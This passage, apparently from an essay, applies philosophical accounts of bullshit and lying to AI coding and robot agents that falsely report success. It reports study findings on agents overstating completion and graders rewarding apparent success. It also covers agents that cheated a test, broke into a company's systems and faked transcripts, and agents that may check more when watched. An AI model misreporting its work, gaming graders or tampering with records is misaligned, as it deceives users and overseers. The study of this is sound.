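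Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from 1,221 of these annotated complaints. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims by comparing them with the records, and 69.3% of these overstated the success of the task. The rest misreported what the agent had observed, cited evidence that didn't support the claim, or gave a faulty technical explanation. (A claim could fall into more than one category.)

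In one case, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code that it said "ensures tables exist" before the program needs them. It re-examined the code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that its routine threw away every database command because each one began with a comment. On average, sorting out a disputed claim took 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of the agent's recorded working time.

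The 69.3% figure shows which kind of false claim agents most often retract, but not how often agents overstate success, because the sample included only claims that a user had doubted and the agent had taken back.

Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, which is much better for estimating a rate. They took one work report from each session that had one and ended up with 435 usable reports. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Allowing for sampling error, the rate for that collection of sessions is probably between 33% and 42%.

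Of these studies, this one comes closest to giving a general rate, but its scope is narrow. The developers had all agreed to public logging of their sessions in early 2026, and Tang and colleagues note that Claude models produced 94.9% of the annotated responses. The count includes faulty technical explanations as well as false reports of success. Yang and colleagues did not label a claim unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test, so the count also leaves out some unchecked success reports.

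### Comparing the claim with the result

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared each coding agent's final report with its actions, its files and the feedback it had received. These records contradicted 6 of the 42 final reports on agents built from scratch, and 3 of the 19 on attempts to improve a working agent.

The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports of completion (22.5%) and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

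Several of the nine closely resemble an agent that reports passing tests without running them. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but it had run only earlier versions, not the one it delivered. Another builder, Qwen3.6, seems to have ignored its feedback, which scored both practice cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. One round later, it called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all its citations resolving.

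Wang and colleagues didn't count a builder's report as unsupported just because the agent it delivered failed hidden test cases. Agents built from scratch averaged only 11.2 out of 100 on those cases, so the count could miss completion claims about agents that barely worked. In 13 of the 33 runs that modified an existing product and delivered an agent, that agent itself made a false report in at least one test case, claiming an outcome that its own logs or state contradicted. The samples are small and the commissions were difficult, so these results also can't establish a general rate.

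*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring unchecked success reports directly. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, controlled simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as laying out cutlery or inserting a graphics card. Each agent decided for itself when it was finished. A separate program then judged success from the physical record, without telling the agent the result.

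| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a claim of completion | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims that a fresh judge could recognise from the agent's last images | 70.2% | 80.9% |

The first three rows come from one test layout per task, and the last two from a later analysis of 23 of the tasks. The agent could have avoided most of the false claims, because the images it already had usually showed the failure. For Codex, the fresh judge was the same underlying model, looking at the images without the history of the attempt.

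These rates also imply that both agents claimed completion after practically every real success. Claude Code was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to claim completion after a success as after a failure, and Codex about 1.4 times. Claude Code succeeded in about 70% of these episodes and its claims were true 74% of the time, so a user who knew the success rate would have learned very little from a claim, about as much as from the shop assistant's yes after RLHF.

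Bai and colleagues tried adding automatic checks on individual actions, such as whether the robot had grasped an object. When the agent received reports of failed actions, the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, but this is a difference of one episode, because each condition had only 16 failed episodes. Checking each grasp also cannot detect when the robot grasps an object successfully but puts it in the wrong place.

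Claude Code falsely reported success in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and in about a quarter of all its episodes. Both rates come from a particular set of robot tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often the same model misreports a software repair.

Developers have started to measure this behaviour in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

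### Does training reward the appearance of success?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described this pattern in an April 2026 post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Smyth and colleagues summarise him as arguing that agents oversell incomplete work because they optimise for "apparent success" rather than actual success or honesty.

Training could produce this without anyone intending it, since training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a completed task and 0.25 for an honest report of partial work. It catches one in five false claims of completion and gives those 0 points. A false claim then earns 0.8 points on average, so the agent scores higher by making one than by admitting that the work is unfinished. This hardly matters on an easy task, which the agent can simply do, but a long and tedious task takes a lot of work, while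 falsely claiming to have finished it still takes almost none.

Many training methods also give one score to the whole attempt. If an agent does good work but falsely claims to have tested it, a high score reinforces the false claim along with the good work.

Some direct evidence supports this account. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and OpenAI, which was in a good position to know, attributed them to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, as we would expect if agents claim success when real success is hard to achieve. Yang and colleagues mention a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions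 more accurate.

No builder in AgentSWE said it had failed when it had succeeded. If builders misreported their work only through confusion, we might expect a few to have made that mistake. However, an admission of partial failure is harder to contradict than a claim that everything works, so such mistakes may be harder to detect.

None of this shows that such rewards caused the overclaims in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues did not test the cause, and they offer a second explanation. The training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did the work it reported. The graders would then never have rewarded a false claim, but the model also wouldn't have learned to distinguish finishing the work from saying it had finished. The difference would appear only on a task tedious enough to skip. This explanation suggests that developers should use longer and more tedious training tasks,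 whereas Greenblatt's suggests that they mainly need graders that are harder to fool.

Some of the optimism may predate this training, as it did when Qwen3.5 judged research proposals in SoundnessBench. If agents are similarly optimistic about their own work, rewards for apparent success may strengthen a habit they had already learned from their training text. Confidence also doesn't always persuade a grader. In one test that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a language model, though more elaborate attacks did better.

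OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks, rewarded them for admitting failure, and reported that this reduced the kind of false claim o3 had made. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and they still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues suspect that pressure to appear finished is present throughout later training, so a narrow correction can't remove it. That may be right, but the models might also have learned to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that they skipped part of a possible one. It is hard to say how much the remedy helped without a version of GPT-5.6 that had no such training.

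A more direct remedy is to have graders compare the report with the transcript. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim to build a detector that does this. On 419 of their randomly sampled reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

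However, a grader that reads transcripts is only as reliable as the transcripts. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation found that some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool use.

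## Whether an unchecked success report is bullshit

In Case B, an agent repairs a program, never runs the tests and reports, "Fixed, and all tests pass." Researchers found many reports of roughly this kind in 2026. Whether they are bullshit depends partly on the definition, and Frankfurt's has several rivals. Most of these began with an example of someone who seems to be bullshitting but doesn't fit Frankfurt's account.

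### Bullshitters who care about the truth

Frankfurt originally held that bullshit requires an intention to deceive, that it falls short of lying, and that its essence is a lack of concern with truth. Carson (2016) offers counterexamples to all three claims in *Frankfurt and Cohen on bullshit, bullshiting, deception, lying*.

Briciu quotes an example from Carson in which an administrator at a university that is very intolerant of atheists asks a professor whether a colleague is an atheist. The professor knows he is and wants to protect him, but fears that a flat denial would be found out. So he replies that the colleague always went to church as a boy and loved singing Christmas carols. This is also false, but the professor isn't worried about being caught in it.

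Now suppose the story about the carols were true, and the professor told it because it was true. He would care a good deal about the truth of what he said, but he would still be dodging the question. If his first answer was bullshit, this one seems to be too. Briciu would call both answers evasive but not bullshit. There may be no way to settle the matter, because people's intuitions about such cases differ.

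Agents can be evasive in the same way. If a user asks whether the tests pass, and the agent replies that it has rewritten the function and added thorough error handling, the reply may be entirely true without answering the question. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) similarly argues that the best-known definitions miss bullshit that tracks the truth. An agent that runs the two easiest tests and reports that "every test I ran passed" might be an example. In Case B, the agent does answer the question. But if Carson is right, we can't clear it just by showing that it has some concern for saying true things.

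In another example, from Stokke, Lisa and her friends are looking forward to a fishing trip. When one friend says she hopes the fishing there is good, Lisa, who has no idea whether it is, exclaims that it is outstanding. Stokke thinks Lisa is bullshitting, and Briciu agrees. But Lisa isn't indifferent to how good the fishing is, since she very much hopes it is good.

Stokke and Fallis had proposed a definition in 2017 that covers Lisa. They treat conversation as a joint inquiry made up of smaller questions, such as whether summers are rainy in Normandy. A speaker bullshits about a question if she answers it without caring whether her evidence suggests that her answer is true or false. Wishing that an answer were true doesn't count as caring in this sense. Lisa would have to fit her answer to what she knows about the lake, and she knows nothing about it.

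In case B, the agent could have found out whether the tests pass by running one command, but it answered without running it. This looks like bullshit by the 2017 definition, if an agent without a mind can count as "not concerned".

The definition's final clause is meant to exclude most liars. For example, Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella for his trip to Chicago, so she tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. In 2017 Stokke and Fallis held that such a liar isn't bullshitting, because she wants the inquiry to end with a particular answer, which she believes is false. By 2025 they were considering whether Louise is both lying and bullshitting. She would say the same thing to sell the umbrella whatever she believed about the weather, so she seems to meet both of their conditionals for a speaker who is not guided by the truth.

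The newer proposal can give a different answer about case B. Suppose the agent skips the tests but would report a failure if it saw one. If it had believed that the tests fail, it would not have said that they pass, so by the conditionals its report isn't bullshit.

Stokke and Fallis also discuss a definition by Easwaran, who thinks there are two ways to bullshit. One is to speak mainly for some purpose other than getting the hearer to believe you because they trust your honesty. The other is to want the hearer to believe you for that reason when you have no view about whether your statement is true. An agent that reports that its tests pass, with no view about whether they do, bullshits in the second way, but an agent that has been persuaded they pass by reading its own code does not.

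### Carelessness about evidence

Briciu goes further and drops the requirement of indifference to truth altogether. He thinks people who trust their gut and never look for evidence are bullshitting, even though they care about the truth. He thinks the same of people who also care about evidence but handle it terribly, such as a parent who does her own research on the internet and tells everyone that vaccines cause autism. In an example by the philosopher Michael Wreen, a man spends years on a system for beating casinos and tours the United States lecturing about it. He sincerely believes the system is flawless, but it is full of silly errors.

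Briciu covers these people by borrowing a distinction between indifference and carelessness. Indifference is an attitude, whereas carelessness is only a failure to take care of something one ought to. Someone may care very much about not passing on a virus and still forget to take precautions. Briciu defines bullshit as stating or implying something while being careless about the evidence for it.

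How much evidence a speaker needs depends on the subject and the occasion, and the speaker's own opinion doesn't settle it. A reliable newspaper is enough evidence for an account of a quarrel between two parties, but not for a verdict on a scientific hypothesis. An agent can reasonably report success without running anything if it corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, but not if it changed how a program handles payments.

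Briciu's definition fits case B most easily, because we can apply it without first deciding whether an agent has attitudes or intentions. It does assume a standard for what the agent ought to have done, but the job can supply one. But the definition also covers a lot of honest error. Wreen's inventor, for example, is sincere and badly mistaken, and many people would rather call him a crank than a bullshitter. In case C, an agent that ran the tests but misread a failure because it skimmed the output might also count as bullshitting.

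### The audience and the text

Kenyon and Saul, in *Bald-Faced Bullshit and Authoritarian Political Speech*, discuss speakers who barely hide that they are bullshitting. Donald Trump once told the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, that the United States had a trade deficit with Canada. He later told an audience that included reporters that he had said this with no idea whether it was true. Trump openly admitted the indifference to truth that Frankfurt thought bullshitters must conceal.

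Kenyon and Saul define bullshitting as speaking with indifference to whether one's words give a particular audience a basis for learning truths. An honest speaker wants the audience to end up with a true belief and a deceiver wants to prevent that, while a bullshitter aims at neither. The same remark can therefore be bullshit to one audience and deception to another. For example, Trump could hardly have expected Trudeau to take his word about the deficit, but he may well have hoped that his own supporters would.

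Their definition also covers some lies that nobody is meant to believe. For example, a student accused of plagiarism knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. He denies it, although the dean obviously knows he did it. He isn't trying to change the dean's mind, and denies it only because doing so spares him punishment.

This may be the closest human parallel to some success reports. If graders gave high marks to attempts that ended with a confident claim of success, the agent could learn to write "all tests pass" because that earns high marks. An agent whose wording was shaped by what pleased graders during training might be quite indifferent to what users later learn from its reports. Case B is bullshit by this definition if the agent is indifferent in this way, but not if it is trying to inform the user and has taken the result for granted.

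Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, thinks Frankfurt focused too much on the speaker and too little on what the speaker produces. In Cohen's example, an honest person who reads some bullshit, believes it and repeats it has shown no disregard for truth, but what she says is still bullshit. Cohen was mainly interested in academic writing, and the fault he found there was *unclarifiable unclarity*, which means that nobody can make the text clear without turning it into something else. He suggests that one sign of unclarity is that adding or removing a "not" makes the text no more or less plausible, which shows that nobody has grasped what it claims.

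"All tests pass" is clear, and a user would react very differently to "not all tests pass". Cohen mentions other faults that can make a text bullshit, including hopeless speculation, such as a confident remark that people think about sex far more today than they did a century ago. The agent's claim is also speculative, but not hopelessly, since anyone can settle it by running the tests. If the tests would in fact pass, the claim can't be bullshit in Cohen's sense, because he doesn't think a true statement can be.

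Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025) recounts Frankfurt's reply that Cohen had refused to define "clear", so he couldn't say how unclear a text must be to count as bullshit. A difficult text may also turn out to be original, and scholars may make sense of it later. Briciu adds that Frankfurt restated many of Cohen's examples clearly, though they often turned out to be trite. These are good objections to the test for unclarity, but they don't address the case of the honest follower. An agent can be such a follower when it passes on a false claim from its helper without checking it.

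Cohen also thinks "bullshitter" has two senses, as "killer" does. A killer may be someone who intends to kill, or anything that tends to kill, such as weed-killer. An agent that regularly produced bullshit would be a bullshitter in the second sense, whether or not it intended to.

| Account | What makes a statement bullshit | Is case B bullshit? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | The speaker doesn't care whether it is true and hides this | Yes, if an agent can do both |
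| Stokke and Fallis, 2017 | The speaker isn't concerned with what the evidence suggests | Yes, if an agent can lack concern |
| Stokke and Fallis, 2025 | The speaker would say it for the same reasons, believing it or not | Only if the agent would also hide a failure it knew of |
| Briciu | The speaker is careless about the evidence | Yes, where the job called for a test |
| Kenyon and Saul | The speaker is indifferent to whether an audience learns truths | Yes, if the report is only a way to finish |
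| Cohen | The text cannot be made clear | No |

### What "not caring" could mean in an agent

Cohen recommended criticising the text rather than the writer's state of mind, partly because readers can see only the text. But an agent's transcript shows much of how it arrived at its report, and researchers can run the same task again with one thing changed, which they can't do with a politician.

This suggests how to approach the verdicts that depend on whether an agent can fail to care about the truth. If a man says the stove is off, we can often tell from what he does whether he cares if that's true. He might go and look, or look only when his landlord is visiting. He might smell gas and keep quiet. We can look for similar patterns in an agent's behavior without deciding whether it has feelings about the truth. Three tests seem useful.

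**The outcome test** checks whether the report changes when only the outcome changes. Researchers could prepare pairs of tasks that look identical to the agent until it runs the tests. The obvious repair would work in one task but fail in the other because of a difference hidden elsewhere in the software. The researchers would then compare how often the agent reports success in each.

Suppose one agent always runs the tests but misreads one failure in twenty. It reports success after every working repair and after 5% of the failed ones. An agent that never runs the tests might report success after every repair, whether or not it worked, and so might an agent that runs them and conceals every failure. Comparing these rates therefore distinguishes occasional error from bullshit and lying, but it doesn't distinguish bullshit from lying.

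It also doesn't explain why an unchecked report stays the same whether or not the tests would pass. If the agent never runs the tests, it can't find out that they fail. A woman who posts a letter and says it will arrive on Thursday would say the same even if the van were about to break down, but she isn't bullshitting. She had no easy way of finding out, and the post is usually reliable.

**The scrutiny test** measures whether the agent checks more when someone is likely to check its work. Researchers could add a note to the task saying that an engineer will run all the tests this afternoon, or that nobody will run them for months. If the agent runs the tests in 90% of cases with the first note and 40% with the second, it clearly can check and can tell when a check would be useful, so it seems to be avoiding detection more than falsehood.

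Both notes should mention the tests, since a mention in only one might remind the agent to run them. The notes should also make the job sound equally important, because a conscientious worker also takes more care over important jobs. If the agent behaves differently under the two notes, that would be more informative than if it behaves the same. An agent that skips the tests under both notes may not care at all, or may not realise that it should run them. It may also suspect that researchers are always watching, in which case neither note would change its behaviour much.

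**The seen-failure test** checks whether the agent reports a failure it happens to see. The command that starts the program could print a line about a failed test, so that the agent sees the line without looking for it. If the agent's report omits the failure, researchers still need to know whether the agent registered the line. They could take a copy of the agent at the same point and ask it neutrally whether any test had failed. If the copy says yes and the original reports that all tests pass, the original looks like case A. If the copy says no, the original looks like case C.

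| Kind of agent | Report changes with the outcome | Checks more under scrutiny | Reports a failure it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests but sometimes misreads them | Usually | No | Usually |
| Runs the tests and conceals failures | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Skips the tests because it is overconfident | No | No | Yes |
| Skips the tests because it is indifferent | No | Probably | Perhaps only if someone might notice |

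The last two agents could write identical reports in case B. The overconfident one is careless, so Briciu would call its report bullshit, but it hardly seems indifferent to the truth in Frankfurt's sense, since it would change its report if it knew better. The other agent is much closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter, because it does what is needed to avoid getting caught and the state of the program matters to it only for that purpose.

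Some agents might not fit either row. Imagine one that runs the tests only under scrutiny but always reports a failure when it sees one. It resembles a manager who would never sign a statement he knew to be false, and so avoids reading anything that might show it is false. By the two conditionals of Stokke and Fallis, he isn't bullshitting, since he wouldn't sign if he believed the statement was false. This seems to be a weakness in the conditionals, because he has made sure that the truth can't affect what he says, which is a kind of indifference to it.

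Cases A, C and D are easier. In case A the agent saw a failure and reported a pass, which is a lie if the agent has beliefs and wants its reader to accept the false claim. The report may also be bullshit if the agent would have written it for the same reasons after a pass. Case C is an error, which might count as bullshit only under Briciu's definition, and only if the misreading was careless.

Case D isn't bullshit by any of these definitions. The agent admits that it skipped the tests, so the user knows what evidence is missing. Briciu notes that speakers are expected to hedge when their evidence is weak, with words such as "apparently" or "reportedly". An agent could still make this hedge useless by adding it to every report, even when it had run the tests. "I have not run the tests" would then be as unconnected to the facts as "all tests pass" is in case B.

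### Lying about the work, bullshitting about the result

An agent that reports "Fixed, and all tests pass" makes a claim about the program and also suggests that it ran the tests. The tests might all pass even if the agent never ran them.

People usually take an unqualified statement as a sign that the speaker has evidence for it. The philosopher Angus Ross, whom Briciu quotes, compares making a statement to other actions governed by rules. Someone who walks off with a suitcase, for example, entitles onlookers to assume it is hers. In the same way, an agent that writes "all tests pass" entitles the user to assume it has seen them pass.

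The agent can tell whether it ran the checks from its transcript, which is already in the text it is working from. Frankfurt's liar has to think he knows the truth, and here the truth is available to the agent. If a person opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading them all in full, we would call her a liar, because she would know that she hadn't. An overclaim like the one Claude Sonnet 5 made in OverclaimBench therefore resembles a lie about what the agent did.

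An agent may have a record of what it did without having a matching belief, since a long transcript may contain hundreds of commands and some systems replace the early part with a summary to save space. Asking a copy of the agent how many proofs it has opened could also help here. If the copy answers "one", lying is a good comparison, but if it answers "240", the false report looks more like a failure of memory.

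Overclaims also show some evidence of indifference, since the agents in OverclaimBench claimed a complete review about as often regardless of how much they had read. A speaker who claims to have finished regardless of how much she has done may be bullshitting about her own work, even when she knows the facts. Frankfurt, in his later work, would allow that she may be lying at the same time. So overclaims can be bullshit even if they resemble lies, but the resemblance means they aren't the clearest examples.

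A better example is an agent that edits the code, runs nothing and reports only that "the bug is fixed". Its transcript doesn't show whether that is true. The agent can't be hiding a failure, because it hasn't seen one, and it hasn't claimed to have done any work that it skipped. If it would have made the same report however likely it was to be right, it spoke without knowing or trying to know whether the bug was fixed, as Frankfurt's bullshitter does.

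Some reports fall between these two cases because they say nothing false about the work but imply something that may be false. Briciu gives the example of Bea, whose friend Ann asks whether Smith has a girlfriend. Bea has no idea but wants to seem well informed, so she says that he has been visiting New York a lot lately. She knows this is true, but she doesn't care whether the girlfriend she hints at exists. An agent does something similar if it writes "I added a test for this bug" without having run the test, since the user will probably assume that the test passes.

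Case B is therefore mixed. Its claim about the program is a good candidate for bullshit, while its implication about the agent's own work is closer to deception. Calling the whole report a lie isn't far wrong, but the user would have much the same practical problem if the agent had said only that the bug was fixed, without mentioning tests.

### Does the agent hide what it is up to?

Frankfurt thought that bullshitters also misrepresent what they are doing. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Frankfurt says the bullshitter hides that the truth of his statements is "of no central interest to him". An agent that has learned to appear successful might hide the same thing, because its report reads like an account of what it found.

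If hiding requires an intention, then whether an agent can hide anything depends on whether agents have intentions, which is disputed. But some things misrepresent what they are without intending to. A hoverfly has stripes like a wasp's because predators mistook its ancestors for wasps and left them alone. Similarly, if graders rewarded a success report because they assumed the agent had checked, and would have given it a lower mark had they known it hadn't, the misleading impression would be part of the reason the agent writes this way.

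This is a fairly good case that the agent misrepresents itself in a functional sense. It assumes that training rewarded the appearance of success, which is plausible, but researchers haven't shown this for most of the agents in the 2026 studies. If agents instead picked up confident sign-offs from ordinary text written by people who had run their tests, that reward doesn't explain the sign-offs. The reports would still mislead users, but Briciu distinguishes misleading from deceiving, and only misleading can be accidental.

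Some coding agents admit that they ran no tests as soon as a user asks, whereas a bullshitter with something to hide would probably keep up the pretence. This is only weak evidence against a settled policy of concealment, because people who get caught often confess too, and an agent may have learned that critical users respond well to agreement.

Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, suggests another reason why concealment may matter less than Frankfurt thought. She argues that bullshitters are indifferent to the responsibility speakers normally take on for what they say, and that they get away with it because other people tolerate it. The context, the wording and the speaker's social position can all encourage that tolerance. Users may already treat an agent's cheerful report of success like an advertiser's slogan. If everyone did, the report would be more like talk in a bull session,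 where nobody thinks speakers are committed to what they say. But many users still take "all tests pass" literally, and employers are unlikely to pay for an agent whose reports they have to disregard.

### The case for mere error

Calling an unchecked success report bullshit may make too much of a simple mistake. An agent whose repairs work 95% of the time has good reason to think the latest one works. A mechanic who replaces a blown fuse and says "that's sorted" before turning the key isn't a bullshitter. If the job is minor and the fault was obvious, he may even have enough evidence by Briciu's standard.

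The suggestion that the agent ran the tests is harder to excuse, but it could also be an error. Agents often begin with a written plan, which may end with "run the tests". When the agent writes its report several hundred lines later, the plan and the record of its actions are both just earlier text, and it might mistake the plan for the record. People do something similar when they are sure they locked the front door because they always lock it. Smyth and colleagues' suggestion that the training tasks were too easy would also fit.

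One difficulty for this view is that the errors are so one-sided, since every report in AgentSWE that the records contradicted was a claim of completion. A defender of the view can answer that the agents are optimistic, and that optimism is a bias in belief, which is different from not caring about the truth. The robot experiments are slightly harder to explain this way. A fresh copy of Codex's own model usually recognised the failure from images the agent already had, so the agent had both the ability and the information to recognise it. But judging a few pictures afresh may be easier than judging them at the end of a long attempt.

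The best experiment for distinguishing error from indifference would combine the scrutiny test with private questions. Researchers would stop an agent after its last edit, before it had run any tests, and make many copies of it. Half the copies would get the note saying that an engineer will run the tests this afternoon, and half would get the note saying that nobody will run them for months. In each half, some copies would carry on and write their reports as usual. The others would be asked whether they had run the tests and how likely they thought the tests were to pass, and their answers would have no effect on the task.

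If case B is just an error, the private answers should match the reports. Copies that wrongly think they ran the tests will say they did, and overconfident copies will put the chance of a pass close to 100%. The note should make little difference to either group.

Indifference would produce different results. Suppose the copies that answer privately say that they haven't run the tests and put the chance of a pass at about 70%, whichever note they received. Suppose also that the copies that write reports flatly claim success without testing in 95% of runs when nobody will check, but in only 30% when an engineer will, and otherwise run the tests or admit that they haven't. The private answers alone would be weak evidence, because a question can prompt an agent to consider something it had overlooked. But an agent that overlooks the tests should do so about equally often under both notes. If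 its estimate stays at 70% while its willingness to claim success depends on whether anyone will check, the claim is hard to explain as a mistake about the program.

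## Whether bullshit is a greater enemy of truth than lying

Frankfurt thought that bullshit does truth more harm than lying. If he was right, an agent that never runs the tests may be worse than one that sees a failure and hides it, which is not how most people would rank them. His argument takes up only a few pages near the end of *On Bullshit*. In outline, it is this:

1. Honest speakers and liars both let their beliefs about the facts guide what they say, the honest speaker in order to report the facts and the liar in order to hide them.
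2. A liar therefore keeps up the habit of attending to how things are.
3. A bullshitter attends only to what it suits him to say.
4. Someone who does this too much may weaken or lose the habit of attending to the facts.
5. So bullshit is a greater enemy of truth than lies are.

Frankfurt also argues that the bullshitter is worse because the liar defies the authority of truth, while the bullshitter pays no attention to it at all. This seems a weak reason, since someone who pays attention to the truth is usually better able to keep others from it than someone who ignores it.

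The conclusion is also broader than the argument for it, which concerns only damage to the speaker. An enemy of truth might instead be something that leaves hearers with worse beliefs, or that weakens the shared expectation that people will try to get things right. Frankfurt had this expectation in mind when he wrote, in a later postscript, that civilised life and its institutions depend on respect for the distinction between true and false. Bullshit could do more damage than lying in one of these ways and less in another.

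### Damage to the speaker

Step 4 is a psychological prediction, and Reitsma (2025) finds it far-fetched in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*. Reitsma imagines Edwina, who works on a television commercial suggesting that a weight-loss pill is safe and effective, although nobody has shown that it is. Edwina has never thought about whether the pill is safe or effective, but she has worked hard to find out what viewers will believe, because the commercial would fail otherwise.

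Edwina's indifference is *local*, since it covers the pill and little else. She may care a great deal about baseball statistics or constitutional law. Frankfurt's argument works only if her indifference becomes *global*, spreading to truth in general, and her job gives her a strong reason not to let that happen. Reitsma adds that someone who had given up on truth altogether couldn't deceive people, because a deceiver has to know what she is hiding.

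It is also hard to remain a pure bullshitter in everyday conversation. If a friend asks Edwina whether she has made sure the pill is safe, she will probably realise that she hasn't read any medical studies, and if she then says yes, she is lying.

Frankfurt could reply that he was writing about a habit rather than an ability. Edwina may stay as sharp as ever and still stop asking whether her own advertisements are true. That would be a loss, and bad for anyone who takes the pill, but much smaller than the loss Frankfurt feared. Reitsma grants that a few people seem to have lost touch with reality in this way, but thinks they are much rarer than ordinary bullshitters.

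There is also some evidence against step 2. In *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, Polage (2017) had students rate how likely it was that various events had happened to them before the age of ten, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). For each student, the experimenter picked four events that the student was fairly sure had not happened. The student wrote false stories about two of them, then tried to convince an interviewer that two had happened: one they had written about and one they had not. Two weeks later, the students rated the events again.

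| What the student did with the event | Average rise in belief that it happened |
|---|---|
| Prepared a lie and told it | 1.51 |
| Told a lie without preparing it | 1.02 |
| Prepared a lie but did not tell it | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.44 |

Belief rose by 1.27 points on average for the events students had lied about and by 0.62 for the others. The difference was statistically significant in the analysis of 45 students (*p* = .03), and telling the lie accounted for about 10% of the relevant variation (η² = .103). Preparing a lie made no significant difference by itself.

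The effect is modest. Most of the chosen events probably started near 2 on the scale, so students still tended to doubt them after lying about them. The students were also lying on instruction, and nobody in the experiment was bullshitting, so it can't show which habit is worse. But it does suggest that liars keep track of the facts less reliably than Frankfurt assumed. One possible explanation Polage offers is that lying makes people uncomfortable and that they relieve the discomfort by coming to believe the lie. This is particularly awkward for Frankfurt because it would mean that liars deceive themselves partly out of concern for the truth, while a bullshitter with no view about the facts has no such conflict to resolve.

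### When a hearer is worse off with a liar

An obvious objection to Frankfurt is that determined liars have done enormous harm. The philosopher Quassim Cassam raises it in the Dublin Review of Books' *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (2026), citing Hitler and Goebbels, who used colossal lies to promote genocide. Cassam thinks bullshitters look relatively harmless by comparison. Frankfurt might answer that he was comparing harm to truth, not harm in general. But a lie that millions of people believe also harms truth, in the sense that it leaves them with a false belief.

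It may be more useful to ask what a hearer can learn from each kind of speaker. Suppose a walker reaches a fork and asks a local guide which of two paths leads to the village. An honest guide points to the path he believes is right, and he is correct 90% of the time. A liar knows the area equally well but points to the path he believes is wrong. A bullshitter picks a path at random.

| Guide | Walker follows the advice | Walker knows what kind of guide it is |
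|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 90% |
| Liar | 10% | 90% |
| Bullshitter | 50% | 50% |

(The figures are her chances of taking the right path.)

A traveler who trusts her guide is much worse off with a liar, whose advice is nearly always wrong, than with a bullshitter. But if she knows the guide is a liar, she can take the other path and do as well as she would with an honest guide. She can't do this with a bullshitter, because his advice contains no information about which path is right.

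People are rarely in either position. More often they know that some speakers are unreliable but not which ones. If one guide in five is a liar and the rest are honest, a walker who follows the advice will be right 74% of the time. If one in five is a bullshitter instead, she will be right 82% of the time. Each liar therefore reduces her accuracy twice as much as each bullshitter does. If half the guides are liars, asking is pointless, but if half are bullshitters, she will still be right 70% of the time.

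The known liar is also less useful than the table suggests. With ten paths instead of two, a liar who knows the way lets her rule out only the path he points to, which raises her chance of guessing right from 10% to about 11%. Many liars also give the same answer whatever the truth is. A buyer learns nothing from a car dealer who knows which of his cars are faulty but calls them all sound, just as she would learn nothing from a dealer who had never inspected them.

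Liars are especially dangerous because they can choose their falsehoods. A guide who works with robbers can give good directions all week and send one rich traveller the wrong way. Anyone who checked a few of his answers would conclude that he was reliable. The bullshitter's mistakes aren't aimed at anyone, so a few checks would expose him.

Reitsma thinks that bullshit is harder to expose than lying. A liar has said something false, so his accuser can quote him. If a commercial only implies that a pill is safe, its makers can reply that they never said so, and the accuser must then show what they meant people to infer. Reitsma concludes that bullshit is in this respect morally worse, since it takes up more of its victims' time and effort. A politician can exploit this by producing so much bullshit that nobody can deal with it all.

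This is a good argument about insinuation, but it gives Frankfurt little support. Reitsma deliberately sets aside indifference to truth and treats bullshitting as deceiving people by implication. Winnie, one of Edwina's colleagues, knows that the pill is unproven, and the commercial she helped make is just as hard to pin down. People can also bullshit in plain words, as Lisa did when she said that the fishing was outstanding.

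Real campaigns usually mix lies, insinuations and indifferent talk. Reitsma doubts that anyone can say which did more to cheat the people who bought the pill. For the same reason, historical cases are unlikely to settle whether bullshit is a greater enemy of truth than lying. Experiments at least let researchers keep the message the same and change only what people know about its source.

### Experiments on liars and bullshitters

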